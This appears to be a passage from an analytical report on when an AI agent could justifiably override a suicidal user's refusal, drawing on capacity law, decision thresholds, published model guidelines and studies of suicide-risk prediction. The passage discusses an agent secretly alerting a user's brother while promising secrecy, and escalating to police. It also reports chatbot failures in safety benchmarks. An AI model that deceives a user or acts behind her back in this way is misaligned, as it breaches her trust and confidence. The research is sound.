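The first premise is long-established common law. Capacity depends only on whether a patient can understand, weigh and communicate her decision, so a foolish decision can still be competent. Christopher Ryan, one of the three, illustrated the second premise in MJA InSight (2014) with the case of a man who had refused treatment for schizophrenia. Ryan said doctors would probably have handled the refusal differently if the illness had been an underactive thyroid. The law in force did not require anyone to check whether the man had capacity.

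For the third premise, Callaghan and colleagues compare two British cases from 2012. Melanie Rabone, a 24-year-old voluntary psychiatric patient, died by suicide while on leave from hospital. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had breached her right to life by letting her go when it could have refused and, if necessary, detained her. Tony Nicklinson, 58 and paralysed by a stroke, wanted a doctor's help to die. The judges refused, but accepted his own account of his life and presumed that he had mental capacity. In Rabone's case, the Supreme Court presumed that she might well lack capacity, without examining whether she could decide to go home. Callaghan and colleagues think the judges were reacting to which death seemed understandable, and that calling someone vulnerable lets a court ignore that person's wishes because of the group they belong to.

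The fourth premise rests on figures for 126,382 Danish psychiatric inpatients, 279 of whom died by suicide. Patients with three or more risk factors were 2.7 times as likely to die by suicide as the others, yet only 1.41 in 1,000 of them did. Even if refusing leave had prevented every suicide among these high-risk patients, hospitals would have had to refuse about 700 of them to save one, and 88% of the patients who died were outside this group. Callaghan and colleagues compare this with the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

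Those numbers alone can't settle the question, because they don't measure how bad it is to refuse someone leave. Many people would accept 700 spoiled weekends to save a life, but not 700 months of forced medication. Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in the US Supreme Court case *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that someone with a debilitating illness who goes untreated is not wholly at liberty, so wrongly releasing her may harm her as much as wrongful detention harms someone else. Callaghan and colleagues reply that Burger was treating mental illness as if it were incapacity, and that advocates of detention tend to play down its harms, including drug side effects that can be permanent.

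The best argument against deferring to competent refusals is that a person's wishes may change. A capacity test establishes whether she can weigh a decision tonight, not whether she will want the same thing a few days later, and she can recover from a night in hospital but not from death. Some psychiatrists add that patients are grateful afterwards, but the evidence that Callaghan and colleagues review is mixed. In one British study, a high proportion of patients who had regained capacity approved of their treatment, while in other studies many patients did not think the coercion was justified. The patients in the British study had lacked capacity, so the result supports overriding refusals only when a person lacks capacity at least as well as it supports overriding competent ones.

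The argument from time therefore justifies a short delay, which Feinberg would allow anyway, but does little to justify weeks of treatment against a competent refusal. Callaghan and colleagues say that doctors with grounds to doubt Rabone's capacity should have assessed it, and let her leave the hospital only if she had it.

Their argument applies most directly to an agent that sends emergency services, because the visit can end in detention. The main wrong in messaging a brother is a breach of confidence, since the message involves no treatment or detention. The Danish figures also describe a broad group of inpatients, whereas the woman in the case has said she is thinking of ending her life tonight.

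### A passing crisis and a settled wish

The appeal to time depends on the wish to die being temporary, as it often is. But some wishes to die are settled, meaning that the person has held them for a long time and in different moods, for reasons she can explain and that fit her other values. Respect for autonomy protects a settled wish much more than a passing one, because acting on a passing wish may defeat everything else she wants.

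Where assisted dying is lawful, an adult can want to die, have capacity and receive help, so not every wish to die can be treated as a symptom. Oregon allows medical assistance for adults whom doctors expect to die within six months, while Dutch law does not require a terminal illness and can cover severe psychiatric suffering. Baroness Hale, one of the judges in *Rabone*, pointed out in an earlier case that the British public supported assisted dying for painful incurable disease but not for other reasons. Yet someone who could live with a disability, she noted, might find the loss of a child or financial ruin unbearable. She thought society should not tell people what to value about their lives, but might be justified in insisting on valuing their lives even when they do not.

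Assisted dying laws all require doctors to assess the patient, and she has to show that her request is considered and lasting. An agent can't establish either from a message sent late in the evening. If a user says she has applied for an assisted death, the agent should not treat the application as an emergency or tell her family about it, since she may have good reasons for keeping it private. She could still be in an unrelated crisis when she writes, so the agent should ask whether she is thinking of acting outside the legal process.

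### Four ways to count a refusal

Suppose the agent is considering a message to the woman's brother and she says no. Her refusal could enter the decision in four ways.

The agent could treat overriding her refusal as part of the burden *c*. With the previous section's illustrative numbers (*H* = 1,000, *e* = 0.2 and *c* = 2), the threshold for the alert is 1%. If overriding her adds 8 units to *c*, the threshold rises to 5%. On this approach, a high enough risk always outweighs her refusal, however competent she is.

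Alternatively, the agent could treat the user's refusal as binding unless her capacity is in doubt, as Callaghan and colleagues propose for treatment. Her refusal would then prevail however high the risk. If her capacity is in doubt, the agent would go back to weighing her wishes against the risk and the chance that intervening works.

The refusal could instead carry a weight that grows with how voluntary it is, in the spirit of Feinberg. If *v* runs from 0 (not voluntary at all) to 1 (fully voluntary) and *W* is the weight of a fully voluntary refusal, the burden of the alert becomes 2 + *vW*. With *W* set at 100, the threshold is (2 + 100*v*)/200.

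Finally, the agent could follow a rule to use the least restrictive action that works. It would then have to try talking with her, offering a crisis line and encouraging her to call her brother herself before it contacted him.

The table gives the risk above which the agent would send the alert despite her refusal, for two versions of the case. In the first, she is sober and consistent and has explained her reasons (*v* = 0.9). In the second, she has been drinking, contradicts herself and was fine this morning (*v* = 0.3).

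| How the refusal counts | Sober and consistent | Drinking and contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the burden | 5% | 5% |
| Bar unless capacity is in doubt | Never | 1% |
| Weight that grows with voluntariness | 46% | 16% |
| Least restrictive action that works | Only if gentler actions fail | Only if gentler actions fail |

At a risk of 20%, an agent that counts the refusal as a burden alerts the brother in both versions, while an agent that uses either the bar or the growing weight alerts him only in the version where the woman is drinking. The bar and the growing weight give different results at some other risk levels. If the sober woman's risk were 60%, the growing weight would allow the alert and the bar would still forbid it. If the drinking woman's risk were 5%, the bar would no longer apply and the agent would send the alert, but under the growing weight it would not. The result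 at 5% counts against the bar, because a person who cannot make a fully competent decision may still mind very much who learns about this, and it seems wrong for her objection to stop counting as soon as someone doubts her capacity.

When a refusal is fully voluntary, the growing weight can have the same effect as the bar. If *W* is 198 or more, the threshold for overriding the refusal reaches 100%, so the alert is never worth sending. Whether *W* should be that high is a numerical version of the long-standing dispute between soft and hard paternalists.

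The least restrictive rule depends on someone deciding what "works" means. If it means bringing the risk close to zero, there may be no action that works, and the agent will keep escalating until it involves the police. The rule is more useful as a limit on the other three. Whatever the agent concludes from them, it should not secretly do something she might agree to if asked.

### Judging capacity from text

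The agent has only the woman's words to go on. It can check whether she understands what she is refusing by asking, for example, what she thinks would happen if her brother knew. It can also ask whether she has been drinking or has slept. It is much harder to judge whether she is really weighing her options, since depression can leave someone able to recite the facts but unable to imagine that things could improve. How fluently she writes or how well she spells doesn't settle whether she has capacity.

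The agent also cannot infer from a suicidal wish alone that the user lacks the capacity to decide. If the wish were proof of incapacity, nobody who wanted to die could pass a capacity test, and the result would depend on what the person decided rather than on their ability to decide.

A person can have the capacity to make one decision but not another, and whether the woman's brother should know is a simpler decision than whether to live. Suppose she writes that he hit her the last time she confided in him. She may lack the capacity to decide whether to live, but she has given a very good reason not to involve him. The agent should take that refusal seriously and suggest someone else.

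The calculation can include uncertainty about capacity in the same way as voluntariness. If overriding a competent refusal adds 100 units and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she has capacity, the expected burden of the alert is 2 + 50 = 52 and the threshold is 26%. The arithmetic is the same as for a half-voluntary choice, but here the agent might be able to find out more. At a risk of 20%, it should not send the alert based on what it already knows. If a few questions could show conclusively whether she had capacity, the agent would send the alert only if she lacked it, and asking would be worth 19 units on average. Real answers will never be conclusive, so asking is worth less than that, but it adds almost no burden.

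There may not be time to assess whether a person has the capacity to refuse treatment. The law generally presumes that adults have capacity, but Australian Emergency Law (2020) quotes Ryan and Callaghan, two of the three critics of coercive treatment, as saying that doctors should give life-saving treatment to a patient who refuses it after a suicide attempt "in all but extraordinary circumstances". This fits with their later view. When someone's life is in immediate danger and nobody can assess her properly, treating her makes it possible to respect her wishes later. By the same reasoning, an agent has a much stronger case for overriding a refusal if the user writes that she has already hurt herself and then stops replying than if she is still talking.

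### Consent given in advance

Suppose the woman had named her brother in March as the person to contact in a crisis. By alerting him, the agent would carry out a decision she had made calmly about this very situation, rather than make one for her. She would have chosen someone she trusted, knowing that what she wrote might reach him. Giving the agent access to her address book for errands involves no such choice or knowledge, even if the agent uses it to contact the same brother.

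Then, in the crisis, she says, "Don't tell him." People can ordinarily withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason. If she has capacity, the withdrawal should normally stand, because she has the same authority over her privacy tonight as she had in March. If she lacks capacity, the March decision is her last competent one on the matter, and following it respects her more than following tonight's instruction would. When the agent can't tell whether she has capacity, her advance consent is a good reason to lean towards the alert, because it makes a mistaken alert less serious, though still wrong. She may have learned something about her brother since March, so the agent should ask why she has changed her mind.

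The hardest case is a "Ulysses contract", named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. If the user wrote in March, "Contact him even if I beg you not to", she foresaw tonight's refusal and asked for it to be ignored. Overriding her refusal is then much easier to defend, though still disputable if she seems fully competent. A product could avoid much of this difficulty by asking users, when they pick a contact, what it should do if they later object. It could also wait a day before removing a contact, as long as the user can still stop an alert immediately by saying that the contact is unsafe or naming someone else.

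### Refusing to help and interfering

An agent that declines to give a user information she could use to hurt herself is not imposing an intervention on her. It does nothing to her, tells nobody and leaves her as free as she was before. Mill's principle limits the power people may use against her, but it doesn't entitle her to anyone's help. Similarly, suicide is lawful under English law but assisting it is a crime, which is why Nicklinson, who could not act alone, had to go to court. Refusing does not require paternalism, since even someone who agreed with Szasz could decline to take part.

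A refusal can still do harm. If the agent ends the conversation, or stops helping with everything else, as soon as a user mentions suicide, she loses company she may badly need and learns not to mention it next time. The agent also wrongs her if it promises to tell no one and then messages her brother while keeping her talking, because this deceives and manipulates her as well as breaching her confidence. It should not promise secrecy it might break, and if it is going to alert someone, it should tell her first unless telling her would clearly put her in more danger.

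### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". It lists requests for self-harm instructions among those where empowering the user conflicts directly with preventing harm, and allows the model to refuse them. Otherwise, the model follows a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. If two of the most basic rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

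OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, making human agency one of five core values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may raise things the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under this guidance, the agent should talk with the woman in the case and urge her to get help. The guidance is also a strong reason not to message her brother on the assumption that she will be grateful tomorrow.

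However, the passage fits her situation imperfectly. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret an angry email and will still be alive to reconsider it. If she dies tonight, she can't finish reflecting, so a model that only supports her reflection may fail to protect the agency that OpenAI wants it to respect. Inaction isn't neutral either, because it leaves her with whatever risk she already faces.

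The revised document's rule on advance consent concerns an impulsive shopper. As thezvi describes it, if a user has told the model not to let her order sweets and later orders some, the model checks with her first, then places the order if she expressly overrides her earlier instruction. By analogy, if the woman says "tell no one", the agent should ask whether she means her brother too, and respect the answer if she says yes. Thezvi objects that users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, and the objection has much more force for a crisis contact than for sweets. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports another of the document's examples, in which the model may rely on priorities a user mentioned earlier if it makes them visible and lets her correct them. The agent would do this by telling the woman, "you asked me in March to contact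 him if this happened."

None of this binds OpenAI itself, whose Trusted Contact alerts go through its own reviewers. The company also applies separate principles to users aged 13 to 17, set out in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), so the answer could change if the woman were 16. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully follow the guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

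Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and character than on rules. When a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude is meant to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. But when a life is at risk, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. Anthropic also prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

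For the woman in the case, that points to much the same behaviour as OpenAI's principles. The agent would keep talking to her, give her a crisis line, refuse anything that would help her hurt herself, and not secretly text her brother. Leaning towards autonomy makes sense for a user planning a dangerous climb, who intends to come back down. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant it to settle what Claude owes someone who may not want to survive the night. Neither company's principles specify how great the risk, or the doubt about her capacity, must be before an agent able to reach her brother should do so against her wishes.

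## Follow-up studies: how well self-harm can be forecast

Researchers test how well *p* can be estimated with follow-up studies. In a *prospective cohort study*, they score a group of people for risk, wait, and record who harms themselves. A *retrospective* cohort study is quicker because it uses existing records. Researchers score people on what the records showed at some past date, then look up what happened next.

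Neither kind measures *p* exactly, because *p* is the risk if the agent does not act, and the people in these studies were getting whatever care their doctors chose to give. If a nurse notices that a patient is in danger and saves her life, her high score counts as a false positive.

### Pokorny's veterans

In 1983 Alex Pokorny published a prospective study of 4,800 men on their first psychiatric admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston. He rated them on a wide range of scales and classed 803 as high-risk because they had a combination of risk factors. Over five years of follow-up, 30 of the 803 died by suicide. The other 773, or 96.3%, were false positives. Among the 3,997 men he classed as lower-risk, 37 died by suicide, more than half of all the suicides in the study.

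According to Nielssen and colleagues, the false positives troubled Pokorny more than the missed cases. He thought some misses were inevitable, because patients hide their plans and their circumstances change. He wrote that a test that found only half of future suicides would still be very helpful if it raised no false alarms. The tests he had would label up to a quarter of patients as future suicides when only 1% to 5% were.

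Ronald Kessler's group later applied machine learning to a much larger dataset, 53,769 psychiatric admissions of US soldiers, and followed the soldiers for a year after discharge. The 5% of admissions with the highest risk scores accounted for just over half of the suicides. Pokorny's high-risk group had included 17% of his patients and 45% of the suicides, so the army model ranked people much better. But only 1.3% of its high-risk admissions were followed by suicide, compared with 3.7% of Pokorny's high-risk patients, because suicide was much rarer among the soldiers over one year than among Pokorny's patients over five.

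### Fifty years of risk factors

Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, pooled 365 studies that tried to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved in 50 years. The average study lasted nearly a decade, but prediction was no better in longer studies than in shorter ones.

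This finding applies to single risk factors, since few of the studies had examined them in combination. *Suicide risk assessment* points out that no therapist would judge a patient by one or two factors alone. Franklin and colleagues urged the field to move from single risk factors to machine learning, which can combine many.

Suicidal ideation is a weak predictor of suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* summarises two 2011 meta-analyses, one of psychiatric inpatients and one of recently discharged patients. In both, the odds of suicide among patients with suicidal ideation were less than three times the odds among other patients. A 2015 meta-analysis of patients with mood disorders found that the odds were only about 1.5 times as high among those with ideation, and could not rule out that there was no difference.

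The woman in the running case is still in a high-risk group, because she has told the agent she is thinking of suicide. The meta-analyses don't contradict this, since their patients were all at raised risk, including those who denied having suicidal thoughts. Someone with serious thoughts of suicide is at much higher risk than the general public. If about 5% of American adults have such thoughts in a year and 0.6% make an attempt, then at most 12% of those with serious thoughts attempt suicide that year, which is 20 times the rate among all adults. Spread evenly over the year, even 12% comes to only about 1 in 3,000 on any one night. None of these studies measured how much higher the risk is when she says "tonight".

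### What machine learning achieved

The most thorough test of machine learning so far is by Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. They searched eight databases up to April 2025 and found 53 studies, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. They included only studies that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, and excluded those that relied on self-reported self-harm or predicted only suicidal ideation.

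The table gives their pooled results. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that an algorithm scores a randomly chosen person who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
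| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Pooled estimates ranged from 45% to 82% for sensitivity and from 91% to 95% for specificity. Individual studies varied far more, with a sensitivity of 7% in one and 98% in another. The pooled sensitivity of 82% comes from *case-control* studies, in which researchers pick people who have harmed themselves and a comparison group who have not, often in roughly equal numbers, and test whether the algorithm can tell them apart.

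This design makes PPV far higher than it would be in a clinic, because PPV depends heavily on the base rate and, with equal groups, half the sample has harmed themselves. In one of the 53 studies, by Edgcomb and colleagues, the algorithm had a PPV of 90% among 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of whom were cases. In a group where 2% would harm themselves, the same algorithm would have a PPV of about 17%. Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by recalculating every PPV with base rates from the cohort studies, which is why the PPV in the last row of the table is only 16%.

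The researchers could not correct the sensitivity in the same way. Part of the gap between 82% and 46% probably comes from the comparison group. One study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, and telling those groups apart is much easier than working out which of two distressed patients will harm herself. An agent's designers should therefore expect similar algorithms to miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves, as the algorithms in the cohort studies did.

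Even the cohort results may overstate the algorithms' accuracy. Where a study reported several algorithms or follow-up periods, Spittal and colleagues generally took the best-fitting algorithm and the longest period, which favours a high PPV. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. They concluded that the algorithms were no more accurate than the traditional risk scales that many clinical guidelines already advise doctors not to rely on.

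### From a flag to a probability

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how likely a flagged person would be to have the outcome in groups with different base rates. They used the *positive likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). A ratio of 10 means that a person who will have the outcome is ten times as likely to be flagged as a person who will not. The pooled ratios in their review ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, so 10 is slightly better than the algorithms achieved.

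By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the *odds* of the outcome by the likelihood ratio. If the base rate is 2%, the odds are 2 to 98. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 makes them 20 to 98, which is a probability of 20/118, or 17%.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 13% |
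| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

Most people who use a general-purpose chatbot belong in the first two rows. Suppose a company screens a million adult users, 1.5% of whom will harm themselves within a year, using a detector with the sensitivity (46%) and specificity (95%) of the cohort studies. The detector would flag 6,900 of the 15,000 people who will harm themselves, miss the other 8,100, and flag 49,250 people who will not harm themselves. These figures assume the company could match the accuracy of algorithms that mostly use medical records. Those records contain diagnoses, prescriptions and past admissions that a user may never mention to a chatbot.

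Those are yearly figures, but the agent has to decide what to do tonight. If self-harm were spread evenly over the year, 1.5% would be about 0.004% a night, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise that to 0.04%. In the illustrative numbers used earlier, the agent should offer a crisis line at a risk above 0.2% and alert a chosen contact above 1%. Getting from 0.004% to 1% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 250. A background score is far weaker than that, but a user's plain statement that she intends to end her life tonight might be strong enough, which is another reason for the agent to rely on what she tells it and to ask her for more.

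### Are the forecasts useful?

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They found that the algorithms fully met only one of 12 standard principles for a screening programme, an adequate understanding of how common the condition is and whom it affects. They object to using the algorithms to allocate treatment because most of the people who later harm themselves would not get it. They would rather give everyone treated in hospital for self-harm an assessment of their needs, treatment for the causes that can be changed, and aftercare that trials have shown to work.

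Seyedsalehi and Fazel had made the opposite case 18 months earlier, in reply to previous critics. They argue that PPV means little until someone specifies the action, and they also object to sorting people into categories at all. With a cut-off of 1%, a patient at 0.9% and another at 1.1% get different care, while the patient at 1.1% gets the same care as one at 20%. A model that gives each patient a probability avoids this. They would judge such a model first by its AUC and its calibration, which suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked, and then by its net benefit or cost-effectiveness in a particular use.

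Their main example is OxSATS, a calculator that Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues introduced in *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* (2023). It uses 11 routine facts about a patient who has come to hospital after self-harm to estimate the patient's chance of dying by suicide within 12 months. The team developed it with Swedish records of more than 37,000 people. On data not used to build it, OxSATS was well calibrated and had a c-index, a measure similar to the AUC, of 0.77. Critics call such values too low. Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply that the most promising models for predicting outcomes in hospital patients with COVID-19 scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

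Fazel is defending his own tool here, but the comparison is fair. However, good calibration in Sweden does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* tested the calculator on patients in England and also recalibrated and updated it. Chatbot users differ from Swedish hospital patients far more than English hospital patients do.

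Specifying the action resolves much of the dispute. As the earlier section on decision theory showed, a flag is useful only if the threshold for acting lies between the risk among unflagged people and the risk among flagged people. The pooled sensitivity and specificity from the cohort studies give the following risks.

| Self-harm within a year | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.9% | 12% |
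| People treated in hospital for self-harm | 10% | 64% |

Ross and colleagues found that a safety plan with follow-up calls was worth its cost in primary care even if fewer than 1% of the people flagged would attempt suicide. Among people treated in hospital for self-harm, even those the detector does not flag have a 10% risk of harming themselves again, so everyone in this group should get the plan, as Spittal and colleagues say, and the detector adds nothing. In the general population, if an action is justified only when the risk is at least 5%, perhaps because it needs scarce staff, the flag separates people who should get the help from people who should not. This is the use Seyedsalehi and Fazel have in mind. If the action is justified only at a risk of 20% or more, nobody in the general population should face it because of a flag alone. Net benefit, the measure they recommend, gives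 the same answer.

They still disagree about how to allocate scarce help. Spittal and colleagues correctly point out that a detector with a sensitivity below 50% will direct help away from most of the people who will harm themselves, but without a detector, a service that can treat only one patient in twenty would miss about 95% of them. A better argument against the algorithms is that a low score can falsely reassure staff, and that scoring patients can distract a service from seeing them promptly and assessing them properly. A trial is needed to find out whether these harms outweigh the gain from better targeting.

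Nielssen and colleagues go further and say that assessed risk alone never justifies detaining or coercing anyone. Seyedsalehi and Fazel's position is compatible with that view. This leaves little dispute about the mildest and most drastic responses open to an agent. It can ask a user about her safety even if no detector has flagged her, and a score this inaccurate is not a good reason to send the police.

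### Forecasting hours and days

Most follow-up studies cover periods too long to match an agent's problem. Only three of the 53 studies in Spittal and colleagues' review predicted outcomes within 30 days, and none used a shorter period. A shorter period also lowers the PPV, because fewer people harm themselves in a week than in a year. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks.

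To study shorter periods, researchers send people brief surveys on their phones several times a day, a method called *ecological momentary assessment*. *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to do so right then. They received five surveys a day, at least 90 minutes apart, and on up to four days a week they also got bursts of six surveys in an hour. They completed 20,255 surveys in total.

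Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A participant's intent to act predicted her later intent for two to three hours, while her desire to die predicted her later desire for about 20 hours. Among participants whose ratings varied enough to compare, intent had changed about a third of the time when two ratings came less than 45 minutes apart. Greater desire to die tended to come before greater intent, but greater intent did not predict greater desire.

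Surveys given hours apart missed much of this. From those surveys alone, Coppersmith and colleagues would have estimated that severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours. Including the bursts lowered the estimate to 1.4 hours. Twenty-five people reported high intent in the ordinary surveys, and six more reported it only in the bursts.

If the woman in the case resembles these participants, what she says at ten o'clock may tell the agent little about her intent at two in the morning, so the agent should ask again during a long conversation. Asking often does not seem dangerous in itself. *Monitoring Within-Person Dynamics in Adolescents Hospitalized for Acute Suicidal Distress*, the protocol for a study of adolescents in hospital, notes that no data so far show harm from asking about suicidal thoughts in this way. Because periods of high intent are short, help that gets her safely through a few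 hours could matter a great deal. The agent should stay alert even after her intent falls, since many participants' ratings rose and fell repeatedly over the six weeks.

The study measured thoughts, not attempts, and its participants were volunteers who had answered online advertisements. *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing* (Czyz, King and colleagues, 2023) is also limited by measuring thoughts rather than attempts. It followed 102 young adults for eight weeks after an emergency department visit, using four phone surveys a day and a sensor wristband. The survey answers predicted next-day suicidal ideation well, but the wristband data predicted it poorly, whether alone or combined with the surveys. This is modest evidence in favour of an agent asking the user how she is rather than going through data from her devices.

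Two recent studies tried to predict behaviour itself over short periods. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, used more than 70,000 predictors from medical records, including doctors' notes on problems such as debt and isolation. They tested their model on 126,800 discharges from US veterans' psychiatric units and looked at the 5% with the highest scores.

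| Period after discharge | Suicides in the top 5% | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 41% | 0.19% |
| 30 days | 37% | 0.39% |
| 90 days | 34% | 0.82% |
| 180 days | 45% | 1.6% |

The suicide rate was highest in the first week after discharge, when the PPV was lowest. Of roughly 6,300 discharges in the top 5%, about 12 were followed by suicide within seven days. The model may be even less accurate than these figures suggest. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.64 for the 180-day forecast, but the shares of deaths they report in the top 5%, 10% and 20% would require an AUC above 0.8. The reported AUC and shares of deaths can't both be right, and if the AUC is correct, the PPVs in the table are too high.

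*A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 602 depressed patients aged 15 to 24 in Guangzhou, mostly inpatients. Thirty of them attempted suicide within 30 days. In the test group of 181, the model rated 15 patients high-risk, and three of them (20%) made an attempt, as did six of the other 166 (3.6%). A 20% rate over a single month is impressive, but it is based on only three attempts. In the data used to build the model, the attempt rate among the tenth of patients with the highest scores was 43%. A fall of this kind is typical of a model that has partly learned the quirks of its first sample. Sun and colleagues say the model is not ready for clinics.

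### Nobody has followed chatbot users

No published study appears to have scored people's conversations with a chatbot and then followed them to see who harmed themselves. Researchers have instead tested whether chatbots recognise and respond well to messages about suicide, which is a different skill from forecasting. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), for example, clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Because simulated users have no later outcomes, such a study cannot show whether a chatbot's risk estimates match how often people harm themselves.

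A follow-up study of real users would have to be large. Even if people with serious suicidal thoughts had a 1 in 3,000 chance of attempting suicide on any given night, the upper limit worked out above, researchers would need about 300,000 nights of conversation to observe 100 attempts. A big chatbot company could collect that many, but it would need users' consent to link their conversations to hospital and death records. It would also have to record what the chatbot did each time, because a user who wrote that she was in danger and then came to no harm may have been at low risk or may have been helped by the reply.

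## Simulated conversations: how language models read and answer suicide risk

Researchers who test how chatbots handle suicide risk usually write the user's messages themselves or have a language model play the user. Clinicians, or a second model following a rubric, then label the messages and judge the replies. These tests put nobody in danger, and researchers can repeat them for each new model. But an invented user has no later outcome, so the accuracy figures only measure agreement with the labels. For example, a filter with 99% sensitivity flagged 99% of the messages that clinicians had labeled a crisis.

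### Reading a message

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that the health technology company Verily built to spot psychiatric crises in text. They used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, with 100 messages each for suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and five other categories. The other half were routine health messages about topics such as appointments, insurance and test results.

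The two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Yet Nelson and colleagues note that clinicians detect psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance. These findings are compatible because recognising that a message describes a crisis is much easier than working out who is in one, and about 91% of these crisis messages stated the danger outright.

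The team also tried the filter on 794 messages from a public safety dataset made by Nvidia, and compared it with two general-purpose filters.

| Filter | Verily's messages: sensitivity | Verily's messages: specificity | Nvidia's messages: sensitivity | Nvidia's messages: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
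| Nvidia NeMo | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

OpenAI's 41.9% understates its filter's performance, because the test included crises such as neglect and psychosis that the filter was not built to find. OpenAI's filter flagged 67.5% of the messages about suicide, while Verily's correctly identified 94.4%. Verily paid for the study and employs both clinicians who labelled the dataset.

The fall in the Verily filter's specificity from 99.2% to 85.9% matters more than the ranking. It is easy to tell a suicidal message from a question about insurance, just as some of the algorithms in the previous section could easily tell emergency patients from healthy people. The Nvidia messages all came from a subset about suicide and self-harm, so the harmless ones were probably harder to distinguish from those that showed risk. A general-purpose chatbot will receive many harmless messages about suicide,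 such as song lyrics and questions from the recently bereaved.

Nelson and colleagues projected what the two specificities would mean for the Verily filter's PPV as crisis messages became rarer.

| Share of messages that describe a crisis | PPV, Verily's messages | PPV, Nvidia's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 27% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |

These projections are for single messages, but people send many. If the filter's errors were independent, a filter with 99.2% specificity would wrongly flag at least one message from 55% of users who were never in crisis and sent a hundred messages. At 85.9% specificity, it would wrongly flag 78% of such users after only ten messages. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use and that people should review the filter's alerts.

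Even when a flag is correct, *p* also depends on how likely a person in crisis is to seriously harm themselves. Suppose that 2% of messages describe a crisis and that 1% of people who send such a message will seriously harm themselves that night. The 1% is invented, because nobody has measured the real figure. If we ignore the small risk among people flagged wrongly, a flagged user's risk is about 0.7% with a PPV of 72%, and 0.12% with a PPV of 12%. By the illustrative thresholds used earlier, a 0.7% risk would justify offering a crisis line but not alerting a contact, while a 0.12% risk would justify neither.

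### Asking about the risk

A flag this uncertain is a good reason to ask the user a question. Chatbots often failed to ask one in tests with VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source benchmark. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, which gave 270 ratings per dimension. The table shows the most common failure they considered to have a high potential for harm.

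| Dimension | Most common serious failure | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Did not respond to signs of risk | 1.5% |
| Confirms risk | Did not establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3% |
| Guides to human care | Gave no specific round-the-clock crisis service | 15.2% |
| Supportive conversation | Blamed the user, or validated too much | 0.4% each |
| Follows AI boundaries | Diagnosed the user | 10.0% |

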